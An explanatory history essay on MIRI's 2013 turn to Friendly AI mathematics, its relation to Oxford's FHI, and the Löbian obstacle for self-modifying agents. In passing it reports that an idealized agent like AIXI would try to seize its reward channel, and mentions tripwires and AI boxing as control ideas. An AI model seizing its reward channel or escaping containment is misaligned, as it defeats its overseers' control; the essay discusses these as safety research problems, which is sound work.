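# MIRI's 2013 turn to mathematics and its division of labor with Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute

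## The two institutes before 2012

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works on the danger that machines much smarter than people could pose to humanity. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was a research group at Oxford University that the philosopher Nick Bostrom led from 2005 until it closed in 2024. In 2013 MIRI moved most of its effort into mathematical research on safe artificial intelligence (AI). By June 2014 it was saying publicly that it would leave most strategic research to others, chiefly FHI. Strategic research is work on how advanced AI is likely to develop and what could be done now to improve the outcome.

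Before 2012 there was little sign of a division of labor between the two institutes, which differed mainly in other ways. One emerged later, at least in outline, but it is harder to establish whether they planned it or each gradually took up the work that suited it.

Until early 2013, MIRI was called the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, or the Singularity Institute for short, so older writing abbreviates it to SIAI.

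### The Singularity Institute

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky and two internet entrepreneurs, Brian and Sabine Atkins, founded the Singularity Institute in 2000. According to MIRI's own history, the founders wanted to speed up progress toward smarter-than-human AI. This was nearly the reverse of the institute's later purpose. According to a note in *The Plan to Singularity*, a planning document from those years, a private research team would design a "seed AI", a program able to improve its own design.

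Yudkowsky soon concluded that such a machine would not have humane values unless someone worked out how to instill them. His *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) described the design features and mental architecture that he thought a benevolent AI would need. According to MIRI, most of its research effort had shifted to this problem by 2003.

The institute was a 501(c)(3) organization, the American tax category for charities, and had no university backing. It depended on donations, most of which came from a few people. *SIAI—An Examination* (2011), written by someone with no connection to the institute, used its tax filings to show that three donors gave a total of $323,000 in 2007, including $125,000 from the investor Peter Thiel. In February 2011, the institute's staff told Holden Karnofsky (2011) of the charity evaluator GiveWell that they spent around $500,000 a year and had received $500,000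 to $700,000 over the previous year, including $250,000 from Thiel.

In early 2011 the institute was spending its money on many loosely related projects. Yudkowsky was writing two books on rationality, and two colleagues were trying to publish papers in academic venues. A fellows program brought in young researchers for a few months at a time. The institute also ran the Singularity Summit, an annual conference with about 1,000 attendees, which by then made a small profit. Its theoretical work included the question of how to build a system that keeps rewriting its own source code without changing its overall goal. That question later became central to the institute's mathematics.

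### The Future of Humanity Institute

Bostrom founded FHI in 2005 with money from what is now the Oxford Martin School, which funded it directly until 2012. The institute was part of Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, and the university initially set it up for three years. Its first website said it aimed to become "humanity's best effort at understanding and evaluating its own long-term prospects." *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024) is an insider's history by Anders Sandberg, one of the institute's longest-serving researchers, who warns that his account is not unbiased.

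AI was only a small part of this at first. FHI's first major project, funded by the European Union, dealt with the ethics of human enhancement, such as drugs that improve memory or attention. In its early years it had just three salaried researchers besides Bostrom, and they felt strong pressure to write papers that other academics would recognize as academic. FHI moved toward AI later, partly by accident. In 2009 Bostrom began a book on existential risks, which threaten humanity's whole future, and the chapter on AI outgrew the rest. It became *Superintelligence*, his 2014 bestseller. In January 2011 FHI held its first conference explicitly about AI and gave attendees an early manuscript of the book.

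The two institutes had ties. Yudkowsky spoke at FHI's 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks. LessWrong, the online forum on rationality that was the Singularity Institute's main community from 2009, grew out of Overcoming Bias, a group blog FHI started in 2006.

### Three kinds of research

In its April 2013 strategy post, MIRI sorted the research it had done into three kinds (MIRI 2013). It defined them more precisely in *2013 in Review: Strategic and Expository Research* (2014).

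Expository research explains clearly what insiders have already worked out but left in conversations, mailing lists or untidy drafts. One example is "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import", a book chapter by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon of the Singularity Institute. An intelligence explosion is a scenario in which AI systems become good enough at designing AI to improve themselves faster and faster.

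Strategic research is the study of how the future is likely to go and what people can do now to improve it. It requires new thinking and modeling, while expository work mostly requires good writing. In 2009 Steve Rayhawk and four colleagues presented a strategic research paper in which they urged AI forecasters to stop telling stories about the future and work with probability distributions over many possible futures.

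Friendly AI research, the technical part, aims to solve the sub-problems of building a stably self-improving AI with humane values. Some of it was still philosophy, including Yudkowsky's "Coherent Extrapolated Volition" (2004). That paper proposes, roughly, that an AI should act on what humanity would want if people knew more and thought more clearly.

MIRI conceded that the line between expository and strategic work is fuzzy, and the line between strategic work and Friendly AI research was not much clearer. Yudkowsky labeled his long 2013 paper on the economics of an intelligence explosion an open problem in Friendly AI, but Muehlhauser classed it as strategy in his review of the year. The labels also date from after the period they describe. The institute's August 2011 plan refers to Friendly AI research but has no separate category for strategic or expository work.

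### Counting the output, 2008–2010

In September 2011 Kaj Sotala, a LessWrong contributor deciding where to donate, compared the two institutes' output in *SIAI vs. FHI achievements, 2008-2010*. He took FHI's figures from its achievement report. The Singularity Institute had no such report, so he pieced its record together from its blog and website. He counted only concrete outputs and left out successes in fundraising and hiring.

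| | FHI | Singularity Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Publications | 3 books, 22 highlighted journal articles, 34 book chapters | 15 papers |
| Citations | 59 to the 22 articles | 1 |
| Talks | 95 | Not counted, but far fewer |
| Media appearances | About 100 since January 2009 | Not counted, but far fewer |
| Policy advice | 23 groups or events | None listed |
| Organized events | 3 workshops and symposia | A Singularity Summit every year, among others |
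| Online | None listed | LessWrong, with over a million unique visitors by the end of 2010 |
| Revenue | About $711,000 (October 2008 to September 2009) | $426,000 (2008), $628,000 (2009) |

Sotala found FHI's record "a lot more impressive overall", though he noted that FHI was less tightly focused on AI. The numbers support him, but he pointed out that some were less impressive than they looked. The three books were one title in hardcover and paperback, and a paperback of a book Bostrom had first published in 2002. Of the 59 citations, 39 went to a single article on cognitive enhancement, which had been on Bostrom's website in draft since 2006. Without that article, FHI's papers had 20 citations. Sotala then added 15 for a technical report on whole brain emulation (copying a human brain into software), for a total of 35.

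So FHI was well ahead of the Singularity Institute's one citation on any version of the count. This was not a lead in research on AI risk, because the count includes everything FHI published, and its most-cited article by far was about enhancement.

The revenue figures also need care. Sotala took the two numbers for the Singularity Institute to be its revenue for each year, and the 2009 figure fits well with the gross receipts of $631,794 that the institute reported to Karnofsky. The FHI figure is a commenter's estimate. FHI's annual report listed about £231,000 in donations and said that donations made up approximately half of its budget, so the commenter doubled the sum and converted it to dollars. The two institutes' incomes are also not directly comparable, because FHI had to pay the university for offices and services and cover pensions, travel and conferences, as another participant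 in the discussion pointed out. The institutes had about the same number of staff. The Singularity Institute paid three salaries in both 2008 and 2009, and for half of those two years FHI's research staff consisted of Bostrom and Sandberg.

Citation counts like these are decent evidence of whether other academics had noticed an institute's work, which the Singularity Institute itself cared about. Its staff told Karnofsky in February 2011 that they were trying to publish to raise their prestige and engage with the wider intellectual world, and he told them that he saw little in their record he would call impressive. One citation in three years is therefore a poor result by a standard the institute had accepted, even allowing that papers from 2010 had barely had time to gather any.

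The counts are much weaker evidence of influence outside academia. During these years Yudkowsky wrote the Sequences, a series of online essays on rationality that runs to about a million words. Sotala thought they might have had more impact than all the articles from both institutes combined, but he saw no way to measure it. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a donor to the Singularity Institute, said in an interview with GiveWell (2011) that the institute's most important contribution, by far, was pointing out the problem of Friendly AI in the first place. Publication counts don't measure that contribution. Tallinn was not a neutral source, however, and he admitted that he knew little about the institute's research output.

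Later that year, a critic drew a harsher conclusion in a post titled *How are you going to address the perceived and actual lack of rigor ...*. The critic argued that essentially no academics believed the institute was doing high-quality research, and that this was probably a sign that it was doing little such research. This is compatible with what Tallinn said, since an institute can be the first to spot a problem and still do little rigorous work on it.

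FHI's publication count had the opposite flaw. Sandberg quotes a remark from the time that a shortage of unrestricted money forced FHI to "chase academic funding pots" and do some work less relevant to the problems it cared about. Sotala's tally presumably includes some of that work. Pressure to publish raises a university institute's publication count, and it is hard to say how much of FHI's lead came from that.

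### Complementary, but along which line?

Muehlhauser, who worked at the Singularity Institute and would later direct it, replied to Sotala that the two organizations were "quite nicely complementary". He said Oxford's name gave FHI credibility and access to funding, which FHI turned into peer-reviewed papers, books with Oxford University Press, conferences and media coverage. The Singularity Institute was independent, so the conservatism of universities constrained it less and it could do odd things that worked. His examples were the Sequences, LessWrong, the Summit and *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, Yudkowsky's very popular fan fiction written to teach clear thinking. FHI also covered a much broader range of topics, while his own institute concentrated on AI risk and the reasoning skills needed to think about it. Another commenter suggested, more tentatively, that FHI had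 the resources of the establishment but had to follow a conservative path, while the Singularity Institute lacked the money and prestige but could try new directions.

Muehlhauser put "foundational works on Friendly AI" at the top of his own institute's achievements, but I don't think this was an early claim to the technical side. His example was *Creating Friendly AI*, which is about design and cognitive architecture rather than mathematics, and he nowhere suggested that strategy belonged to Oxford.

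One comment in the thread comes close to the later arrangement. The commenter observed that FHI had started with academic respect and moved toward existential risk, while the Singularity Institute had started with existential risk and was moving toward academic respect. Since the Singularity Institute was thinking of spinning off its rationality training, the commenter suggested that perhaps it should hand its existential-risk work to FHI as well. The commenter then sketched a version in which mathematically talented people would go to the Singularity Institute to work on Friendly AI theory, and other bright researchers would work on existential risk in a collaboration between the two institutes.

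This was a reader's idea, which the reader called "fanciful", and it doesn't establish where the division of labor began. It also did not fully separate the work, since the Singularity Institute's AI researchers would have kept contributing to papers on existential risk, partly to get their names into journals.

By 2011, both institutes had worked on both strategy and mathematics. At the Singularity Institute, Carl Shulman had presented a paper on arms control and intelligence explosions in 2009, and Salamon had given an invited talk on long-term AI forecasting. The institute had also built an online tool for estimating the probability of advanced AI. Peter de Blanc, a visiting fellow there, wrote a theoretical paper in 2009 on expected utility in a universal AI. At Oxford, Stuart Armstrong's technical report "Utility Indifference" (2010) described a way to design an AI's goals so that the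 AI does not care whether a particular event happens. FHI hired one technical AI safety researcher in 2011 and another in 2012.

The Singularity Institute's *Strategic Plan* (August 2011) did not separate the two kinds of work either. It listed Friendly AI theory, estimating the current level of AI risk, and modeling the paths to an intelligence explosion under a single core strategy of solving open research problems. The institute hoped that a new organization would take over rationality training so that it could focus on Friendly AI research, but its priorities for the following year were public-facing research, outreach and fundraising, better management, and the Summit. The plan mentions FHI once, as a possible partner for workshops if the institute's fundraising grew by $500,000.

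## The decision of April 2013 and its reasons

In April 2013, after three months of planning, MIRI announced that it would put less effort into public outreach and shift its research toward the mathematics of Friendly AI. It had already been moving in this direction since 2011, when it was still the Singularity Institute.

In its August 2011 plan, the Singularity Institute hoped to hand over rationality training. It also expected Yudkowsky to finish his books on rationality and return to Friendly AI research, even if donations stayed flat. If donations grew by $500,000, it wanted to run a two-week summer program for young people who had excelled in mathematics and computing contests. So it was looking for mathematicians well before it decided in April 2013 to put mathematics first.

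*Singularity Institute Strategic Plan 2011* (2011) gives particular credit for the plan to Louie Helm and Luke Muehlhauser, who had both arrived as interns that April. Muehlhauser took over the institute from Michael Vassar around the end of 2011 and led it through the changes of the next two years.

### Karnofsky's critique and the reply

In May 2012, Karnofsky published a long post on LessWrong explaining why GiveWell would not recommend the institute to donors. He objected to its ideas and to how it operated.

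He argued that a superintelligent machine built to pursue a "Friendly" goal would be extremely dangerous, however carefully people had designed the goal. Even if 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the argument for the machine's safety, he put the chance of disaster above 90%, reasoning that complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them along the way. He also thought the institute had neglected a safer alternative, which he called "tool" AI. Google Maps, for example, scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the user decides whether to take it. An "agent" would carry out the action it judged best. Finally, he found the institute's scenario so specific that he gave more than 90% odds that its distinction between Friendly and unfriendly goals would prove meaningless, irrelevant or unimportant.

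Karnofsky's complaints about the organization included weak public arguments, few impressive endorsements, and the theft of $118,803 in 2009, when the budget was $541,080. Two other complaints bear more directly on the later decision. The institute existed to develop a theory of Friendly AI, but as far as he could tell, its core staff mostly wrote LessWrong posts, taught rationality and did other things with little connection to that goal. He also said it had passed up chances to create "feedback loops", meaning outside tests that would show whether its work was any good.

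Muehlhauser had read a draft of Karnofsky's *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012) and generally agreed that its complaints were either correct or that the institute had not answered them clearly in writing. In the comments under the post, Yudkowsky added that he had always known he couldn't run the organization himself, and that the people he had hoped would run it had not succeeded either.

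Muehlhauser responded in full in July, in *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute* (2012). He accepted that the institute had done more movement-building than research. He explained that a Friendly AI team would need at least a few million dollars a year and enough gifted, altruistic people who cared about AI risk, and that until very recently the institute had lacked both. It had been building a movement to get them.

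In reply to the point about tools, Muehlhauser quoted Yudkowsky's description of a Friendly AI specialist as someone who can read a mathematical specification of an AI and see what the machine would do in the real world. Yudkowsky's example was AIXI, AI researcher Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent. A specialist reading its equations would notice that the agent would try to seize control of the channel that delivers its rewards. Yudkowsky said people would need this skill to build either a tool or an agent. So by mid-2012 the institute was already defending its special expertise as mathematical.

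The timing only partly supports reading the April 2013 decision as a concession to Karnofsky, who had accused the institute of not doing the work it now turned to. Muehlhauser's *Revisiting SI's 2011 strategic plan* (2012) describes the move from movement-building to Friendly AI research as "a shift I have been fighting for" since he became director, months before Karnofsky's critique. He added that the institute's supporters were anxious to see it too. One of them, Jaan Tallinn, had told Karnofsky in a 2011 interview with GiveWell that he wanted more insights and tools for making AI development safer, such as hidden "tripwires" that would shut down a misbehaving machine.

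Karnofsky's critique probably strengthened the case for a change that the new director already wanted, and it made the old mix of activities harder to defend, but it is unlikely to be the reason the institute chose mathematics. Karnofsky had not asked for more Friendly AI theory. He expected it to be irrelevant, and thought that if it had any effect on the risk of extinction, it would increase it. The feedback loops he suggested were better endorsements and useful innovations, preferably ones with commercial value.

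### Giving up the other work

By July 2012 the institute had set up the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) as a separate nonprofit to take over rationality training. Muehlhauser thought this was perhaps the most impressive thing the institute had done that year, but it took a lot of staff time, and he blamed it for much of the institute's slow progress on its other goals. He described the spin-off as a large part of "trimming SI down into being primarily an FAI [Friendly AI] research institute". Anna Salamon left to direct the new center.

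The institute next sold the Singularity Summit. According to MIRI's *January 2013 Newsletter* (2013), Singularity University, a separate organization with a similar name, approached the institute in late 2011 about buying the conference, and the deal closed in December 2012. The institute put most of the proceeds into a fund for Friendly AI researchers that could not be used for daily operations. In Singularity University's press release, Muehlhauser said that the sale would help expand the institute's "technical research program" and that the institute was looking to hire mathematicians and theoretical computer scientists.

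That January, MIRI (2013) explained that it had agreed to change its name as part of the same deal, so that people would stop confusing the two organizations. The change had nothing to do with the turn to mathematics a few months later.

In the Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012), Muehlhauser declared its movement-building "Mission Accomplished Well Enough to Pivot to Research." He wrote that the community was now large enough to supply qualified researchers, if the institute could afford to hire them. He had said in July that a Friendly AI team would cost millions a year, and there is no sign that the institute had that kind of money. It raised $230,000 in a fundraiser that ran from December 6 to January 20, and the newsletters gave no price for the Summit.

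### The workshop and the planning

The institute had meanwhile tried a much cheaper way of doing research. From November 11 to 18, 2012, it held a workshop with four participants, whom MIRI (2013) listed as Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano of UC Berkeley, and Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász of Google. Only Yudkowsky came from the institute. They produced a new probabilistic logic, and MIRI later called the week "surprisingly productive". When MIRI published its 2013 strategy, a second workshop with 12 participants was under way, and it expected further ones to cost about $5,000 each.

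From January to March 2013, MIRI spent dozens of hours on strategic planning and took advice from more than 20 people outside the organization. It did not publish their names or what they advised. At least one of them apparently disagreed with the resulting plan, because Muehlhauser later reminded one of its critics that he had asked for their feedback during the planning.

It is hard to tell how open the question still was in January. The institute had already announced a pivot to research, started looking for mathematicians and set aside the Summit money for Friendly AI researchers. The planning may well have settled how much strategy work to keep, or whether to put mathematics ahead of philosophy.

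### MIRI's Strategy for 2013

MIRI published the outcome in April 2013 as "MIRI's Strategy for 2013", a blog post that it described as an update and not a detailed strategic plan. But MIRI later added a note to its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Strategic Plan 2011* calling that plan obsolete and directing readers to the 2013 priorities, and in 2014 it referred to the post as its "April 2013 strategic plan".

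MIRI explained that it had once conducted research, taught rationality and run the Summit, but now did only research, apart from some limited help with running the Summit. The post was mainly about which research to do.

MIRI divided Friendly AI research into philosophy problems, which nobody yet knew how to state precisely, and math problems, which could be stated precisely enough for a mathematician to work on. The philosophy problems included how to extrapolate human values. MIRI's example of a math problem was the Löbian obstacle, which makes it hard for an agent that reasons by formal proof to trust a successor that uses the same proof system.

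MIRI hoped that all the philosophy problems would turn into math problems in time, and there were precedents. People talked loosely about information until Claude Shannon defined it mathematically in 1948, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern did something similar for rational choice. These examples show that such a conversion is possible, but not that it will happen for human values, and they leave out the philosophical questions that nobody has managed to convert.

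MIRI's choices for the year were as follows.

| Kind of work | Decision for 2013 | What MIRI mentioned about others |
|---|---|---|
| Public outreach | Much less effort | FHI and Cambridge's CSER were doing more, which was a reason to cut back |
| Expository research | Little investment | Bostrom's forthcoming book and a forthcoming survey article would cover much of the ground |
| Strategic research | A minority of the research budget | It was pleased to see FHI's work |
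| Friendly AI philosophy | Lower priority than mathematics | Nothing |
| Friendly AI mathematics | First priority | Outside mathematicians might contribute |

CSER is the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge University. Muehlhauser later added a phrase to the post to clarify that he doubted the value only of exposition "of the kind we can easily purchase", meaning introductory material that 20 or more people could write. Explaining insiders' unwritten ideas was a different and much harder job.

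MIRI planned to produce mathematics through more workshops, visiting fellowships and a set of open problems that Yudkowsky would write up. It did not promise to hire researchers. Money was one reason, but MIRI put more weight on not yet knowing how to produce this kind of research efficiently. It saw small workshops as a quick and cheap way to find out.

### Is strategic research harder to buy than mathematics?

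MIRI thought that more strategic research would be very valuable if it was done well, but gave three reasons for spending only a minority of its research budget on it. One was that good strategic research is hard to buy. Very few people knew enough about AI risk and were strong enough analysts to contribute, and newcomers struggled to catch up because most of the existing analysis had not been written down clearly.

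This point is about what an extra dollar would achieve, so it fits with keeping the strategists MIRI already had. But in July 2012, less than a year earlier, Muehlhauser admitted in *Revisiting SI's 2011 strategic plan* that the institute had done little to estimate the level of AI risk, and he wished he had had the cash to hire a researcher to continue work like his own strategic analysis. So he thought then that money could buy at least some useful strategy work, though he may have changed his mind once he knew more about who was available.

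A bigger difficulty is that the institute had described Friendly AI researchers as even scarcer than strategists. Muehlhauser's *Building toward a Friendly AI team* (2012) said that team members would need roughly the mathematical ability of a medalist at the International Mathematical Olympiad. They would also have to be trustworthy, altruistic, hard-working, unusually rational and deeply committed to reducing AI risk. Muehlhauser warned that the number of people on Earth who qualified "may be very close to 0". By that standard, the shortage of strategists was a weak reason to choose Friendly AI over strategy.

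But MIRI no longer needed the same kind of researcher. Muehlhauser had wanted trustworthy, committed team members because most of their work would be on AI designs that could be dangerous in other hands. Someone at a weeklong workshop on a publishable problem needed only the right mathematical background and some interest. MIRI could get mathematical work in small amounts from people who had other jobs, but it had no equivalent way to get strategy work. That makes the argument fairly convincing for 2013, provided that the problems suitable for outsiders were also the ones that mattered.

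It also seemed temporary. MIRI expected Bostrom's book to help newcomers catch up, so strategic research should have become easier to buy after the book came out in 2014.

### Did MIRI have a comparative advantage?

MIRI also claimed a comparative advantage in Friendly AI research. Yudkowsky had done more than anyone to develop the technical side of the theory, and MIRI had become a hub for the research by hosting workshops.

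One party has a comparative advantage in an activity if it gives up less other work to do it than the other party would. Being better at the activity is not enough. Suppose, with invented numbers, that in a year MIRI could produce either four mathematical results or four strategy papers, and FHI either one result or three papers. MIRI would be better at both, but it would give up one strategy paper for each mathematical result, while FHI would give up three. MIRI would therefore have the comparative advantage in mathematics, and FHI would have it in strategy.

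MIRI made only part of this comparison. It argued that Yudkowsky was ahead on the technical side but did not discuss how much strategic research he would give up or how well others could replace it. The loss was not trivial, since he had just spent most of January through March on the economics of an intelligence explosion, which MIRI counted as strategic research.

The claim is still plausible, because FHI was already producing strategy research and few people anywhere were working on the mathematics. But Oxford did have some technical talent. MIRI's own examples of Friendly AI mathematics included papers by Daniel Dewey, a Singularity Institute research associate whom FHI had hired by July 2012.

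Yudkowsky's lead was a weak basis to build on, though. In 2011, someone replying in the thread *How are you going to address the perceived and actual lack of rigor ...* credited him with a disproportionate share of the work in this area, and Herreshoff with a smaller part. But the same person noted that blogging and his book had kept Yudkowsky very busy for several years, and that he was reluctant to release work he thought relevant to building advanced AI. In July 2012, Muehlhauser claimed that Yudkowsky had spent far more time than anyone else on the mathematical sub-problems. Time spent is a weak substitute for results, however, and one commenter on the plans for a Friendly AI team complained that none of the institute's core people had any interesting accomplishments in mathematics.

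The open problems illustrate how much depended on Yudkowsky's schedule. In July 2012, Muehlhauser told readers to expect Yudkowsky's series on them in late August. In April 2013, Yudkowsky was still drafting his explanation of the Löbian obstacle. In October, he listed describing "a bunch of open problems" as his next task, according to the grant-maker Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013).

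The claim to be a hub was better supported. Three of the four people at the first workshop came from outside MIRI, and the workshop produced a result that other mathematicians could examine. If MIRI could regularly attract such people, its advantage would depend less on how much mathematics Yudkowsky produced himself.

### Would academics pay more attention to mathematics?

MIRI's remaining reason was that mathematics gets academic "traction" more easily. Strategic research on AI risk crosses several disciplines, has to be speculative, and often relies on assumptions that other researchers reject, such as the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. A mathematician can understand a clearly stated problem without accepting any of this, and can enjoy working on it without thinking it has social importance.

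The evidence was the response to a draft of a mathematical result that MIRI had recently posted on its blog. Within hours, the Fields Medalist Timothy Gowers and several other professional mathematicians had read it and commented.

This was a remarkable response for an institute that was not well integrated with academia, and it is decent evidence that good mathematicians would look at MIRI's work. But MIRI needed people to work on the problem, which takes far more effort than commenting on a draft. This was also only one draft, and MIRI presumably mentioned it because it had gone so well.

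The contrast with strategy research was also less sharp than MIRI suggested. In its January 2013 newsletter, MIRI had credited the philosopher David Chalmers with introducing the singularity to mainstream philosophers in two papers. Chalmers had spoken at the Summit, and MIRI listed one of his papers as an example of expository research. So non-mathematical work that relied on controversial assumptions could reach academics, at least when a prominent academic wrote it.

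Mathematics offered something close to the feedback that Karnofsky had found missing. Outsiders with no loyalty to MIRI could check whether a proof was correct, though not so easily whether it had anything to do with safe AI. Karnofsky had quoted Wei Dai, a LessWrong contributor, who made this point by comparison with cryptography. Cryptographers sometimes prove that a scheme is secure and then discover a mistake in the proof, or find that their formal definition of security was the wrong one. Gowers and his colleagues were well placed to catch the first kind of mistake in MIRI's work, but the second kind is harder to catch for people who take up a problem only because the mathematics is interesting.

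### Outreach and strategy

The post describes a division of labor in the ordinary sense, because MIRI was cutting its outreach partly on the grounds that other institutes could do the job better. FHI had increased its public outreach on human-friendly AI, CSER was starting to do the same, and both had the prestige of an elite university, which MIRI could not match. MIRI also doubted that more outreach of its own would achieve much. Since these reasons concern outreach, it would be too simple to read the post as the moment when MIRI took the mathematics and gave strategy to Oxford.

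MIRI treated strategic research differently. It was "pleased to see" FHI's work on the subject and noted that the two institutes had often collaborated on it. But MIRI gave three reasons for limiting its own strategic research, and none was that FHI would do it instead. Comparative advantage comes closest, since it makes sense only if someone else can do the other work, but MIRI didn't say who. MIRI did not write of leaving most strategic research to FHI until *Our mid-2014 strategic plan* (2014).

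MIRI continued to work on strategy in 2013. Carl Shulman, a staff researcher, was to spend nearly all of the year on it. Even if Yudkowsky did no strategy work after March, the time he had already spent on it and Shulman's year would together make up more than half of the two men's combined working time. Strategy could still get a minority of the research budget, as MIRI said it would, because workshops, fellowships and other researchers also cost money. MIRI gave no budget figures, so this can't be checked. But the staff time suggests a more gradual change than the phrase "a shift to FAI math research" implies.

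In his July 2012 reply to Karnofsky, Muehlhauser repeated his view that MIRI and FHI were complementary. He quoted Bostrom, who also saw an advantage in having one institute inside academia and another outside it.

Muehlhauser then gave examples of projects that his own institute could probably do better, including a write-up of the open problems in Friendly AI and a scholarly wiki on AI risk with dozens of part-time contributors. So nine months before the April decision, he did not think of exposition as FHI's job and mathematics as his own institute's.

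### Why Muehlhauser "helped flip" MIRI

In a LessWrong comment later in 2013, Muehlhauser explained more fully why he had "helped flip MIRI to a focus on technical research". As in the April post, he mentioned the quick reaction to MIRI's mathematical result, and he added that technical work brings prestige, which helps with outreach and recruitment. He also gave new reasons, including several arguments that mathematics would be good for strategy.

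One of Muehlhauser's arguments was that technical research attracted the very smartest young people better than forecasting or philosophy did, and that some of them would later turn to strategic questions. In the long run, a focus on technical research might therefore do more for strategy than a focus on strategy itself. His example was Christiano, who had won a silver medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad and co-written a paper on quantum money before he was 20. Christiano first became interested in the field through an intellectual puzzle, how to use cryptography to keep an AI safely in a box. He then spent more than 200 hours talking with Shulman, and Muehlhauser now considered him one of the most useful superintelligence strategists.

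Christiano's example shows that someone can become a strategist through technical work, but he is only one case and a very unusual person. His path also depended on Shulman. If Christiano became a strategist by talking for 200 hours with Shulman, who already was one, then a technical program produces strategists only while experienced strategists are around to teach them. That is a reason to keep people like Shulman close to the mathematicians, and it weakens the case for moving strategy elsewhere.

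Muehlhauser also expected that MIRI could answer some strategic questions only by trying to build Friendly AI. These included how much harder it is to build than advanced AI in general, how many people could work on it in parallel, and how much of the research they could safely do in public. He compared this to a startup, whose founders should think about strategy at first but then have to build to find out what works. He also thought that people inside a science usually reason better about its safety and ethics than outsiders do.

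This is reasonable as a general rule, but it fits MIRI's plans for 2013 only loosely. The plans were for workshops on formal problems, which are far from building an AI. The workshops could show whether outside mathematicians were able to contribute, and perhaps how well they could divide the work. It is much less clear how the workshops could show the relative difficulty of building a Friendly AI, since nobody had built advanced AI of any kind.

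Muehlhauser also argued, more directly, that humanity would be better off with more Friendly AI research on hand when advanced AI was clearly about to arrive. He made an exception for research that helped others build an unfriendly AI, so MIRI was sticking to work it considered safe to publish. He doubted that MIRI would build most of a Friendly AI itself, but did not rule out having to if no larger or better-funded group tried. Adding to the available research was a more modest goal than assembling the team he had described in 2012, and it did not require MIRI to keep its researchers or their work to itself.

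Finally, he wrote that MIRI had spent most of its history on strategic research and movement-building, but that FHI, CFAR and the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a charity that shared offices with FHI in Oxford, were now doing those things "pretty well" too. It therefore made sense for MIRI to concentrate on Friendly AI research, where Yudkowsky gave it a comparative advantage.

This comes closer to a division of labor than anything in the April post. Muehlhauser did not say which organization had taken over which task, but for strategic research he must have meant mainly FHI, since CFAR taught rationality and CEA worked mainly on movement-building. FHI's work was now a reason for MIRI to do something else. But Muehlhauser was describing how the field looked to him in 2013, and he did not mention any agreement with Oxford or suggest that FHI had chosen its research with MIRI's plans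 in mind.

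## The mathematics MIRI turned to

Most of MIRI's mathematics in 2013 and 2014 dealt with programs that reason about other programs or themselves. An AI that can rewrite its own code, or build a better AI, might produce a successor that no longer pursues the original goal. MIRI wanted to know how an AI could prove in advance that this would not happen. The main difficulty was a theorem the logician Martin Löb published in 1955.

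### Löb's theorem

A formal theory consists of axioms and rules for deriving further statements from them. Peano Arithmetic, for example, is a standard theory of the whole numbers. Logicians can code any proof as a number, so a theory about numbers can also express statements about proofs, including its own.

Let T be a theory that includes Peano Arithmetic, and let □C stand for the sentence "T proves C". Löb's theorem states that if T proves □C → C ("if T proves C, then C"), then T proves C. T can therefore prove □C → C only when it can prove C anyway, although one might expect it to prove □C → C for every sentence C, since this only means that T's proofs are reliable.

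Suppose C is the false statement 0 = 1. Then □C → C amounts to the claim that T is consistent, because a consistent theory never proves 0 = 1. By Löb's theorem, a theory that proves its own consistency also proves 0 = 1, which is Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

The proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence L that refers to itself. Gödel's methods make it possible to write L so that T proves L equivalent to □L → C, which means "if T proves L, then C".

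1. If T proves L, then T also proves □L, because checking a proof is mechanical. L and □L together give C, so T proves C as well. T can carry out this argument itself, so T proves □L → □C.
2. By assumption, T proves □C → C. Combining this with step 1, T proves □L → C.
3. But □L → C is equivalent to L, so T proves L.
4. Since T proves L, it also proves □L. By step 2, it proves C.

### The Löbian obstacle

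Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff applied this theorem to self-modifying AI in a paper of about 20,000 words. Yudkowsky announced the paper in June 2013 in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*. A "tiling" agent approves the construction of very similar agents with similar goals, so the pattern repeats from one generation to the next.

Consider an agent with a goal G that reasons in a theory T. It takes an action b only if it can prove in T that doing b will achieve G, written b → G. It is thinking of building a successor with the same goal, theory and rule for choosing actions.

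1. Building the successor is itself an action, so the agent must first prove that whatever the successor does will achieve G.
2. The agent can't check the successor's actions one by one, because it doesn't know what they will be. It only knows that the successor will do b if T proves b → G.
3. To conclude that b really does achieve G, the agent needs the principle "if T proves b → G, then b → G". It has to prove this in T for every possible b.
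4. By Löb's theorem, if T proves that principle for every b, then T proves b → G for every b. The agent could then prove that any action at all would achieve its goal, so its proofs would be worthless as a guide to action.
5. If the agent accepts the same principle for all statements, and not only those about its goal, then T proves 0 = 1 and is inconsistent.

In this argument, the first agent can't approve its successor even though the two reason in exactly the same way. The same problem arises if the agent only wants to keep running its existing code, because it can't establish that its own reasoning is sound.

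The argument applies only to agents that require a formal proof before they act. Critics soon questioned whether real AI systems would work this way, but the obstacle is proven within the model.

### Successors with weaker theories

One way around the obstacle is to give each successor a weaker theory. Let PA+1 be Peano Arithmetic plus an axiom that Peano Arithmetic is consistent, PA+2 be PA+1 plus an axiom that PA+1 is consistent, and so on. An agent that uses PA+10 can trust a successor that uses PA+9, at least for some kinds of goal, and that successor can trust one that uses PA+8. After ten steps the agents are down to plain Peano Arithmetic and the sequence has no weaker theory left, even though each new version of the machine is supposed to be more intelligent than the last.

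Yudkowsky and Herreshoff removed the limit with an infinite sequence of theories, each of which proves that the next is sound (proves only true statements). The theories are consistent but not sound, so an agent using one would rely on a theory with some false theorems.

In December 2013 Christiano and Benja Fallenstein found a sequence without this defect. Fallenstein's *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent* defines the theory Tₙ as Peano Arithmetic plus the axiom that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent if the number n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, the standard set of axioms for set theory.

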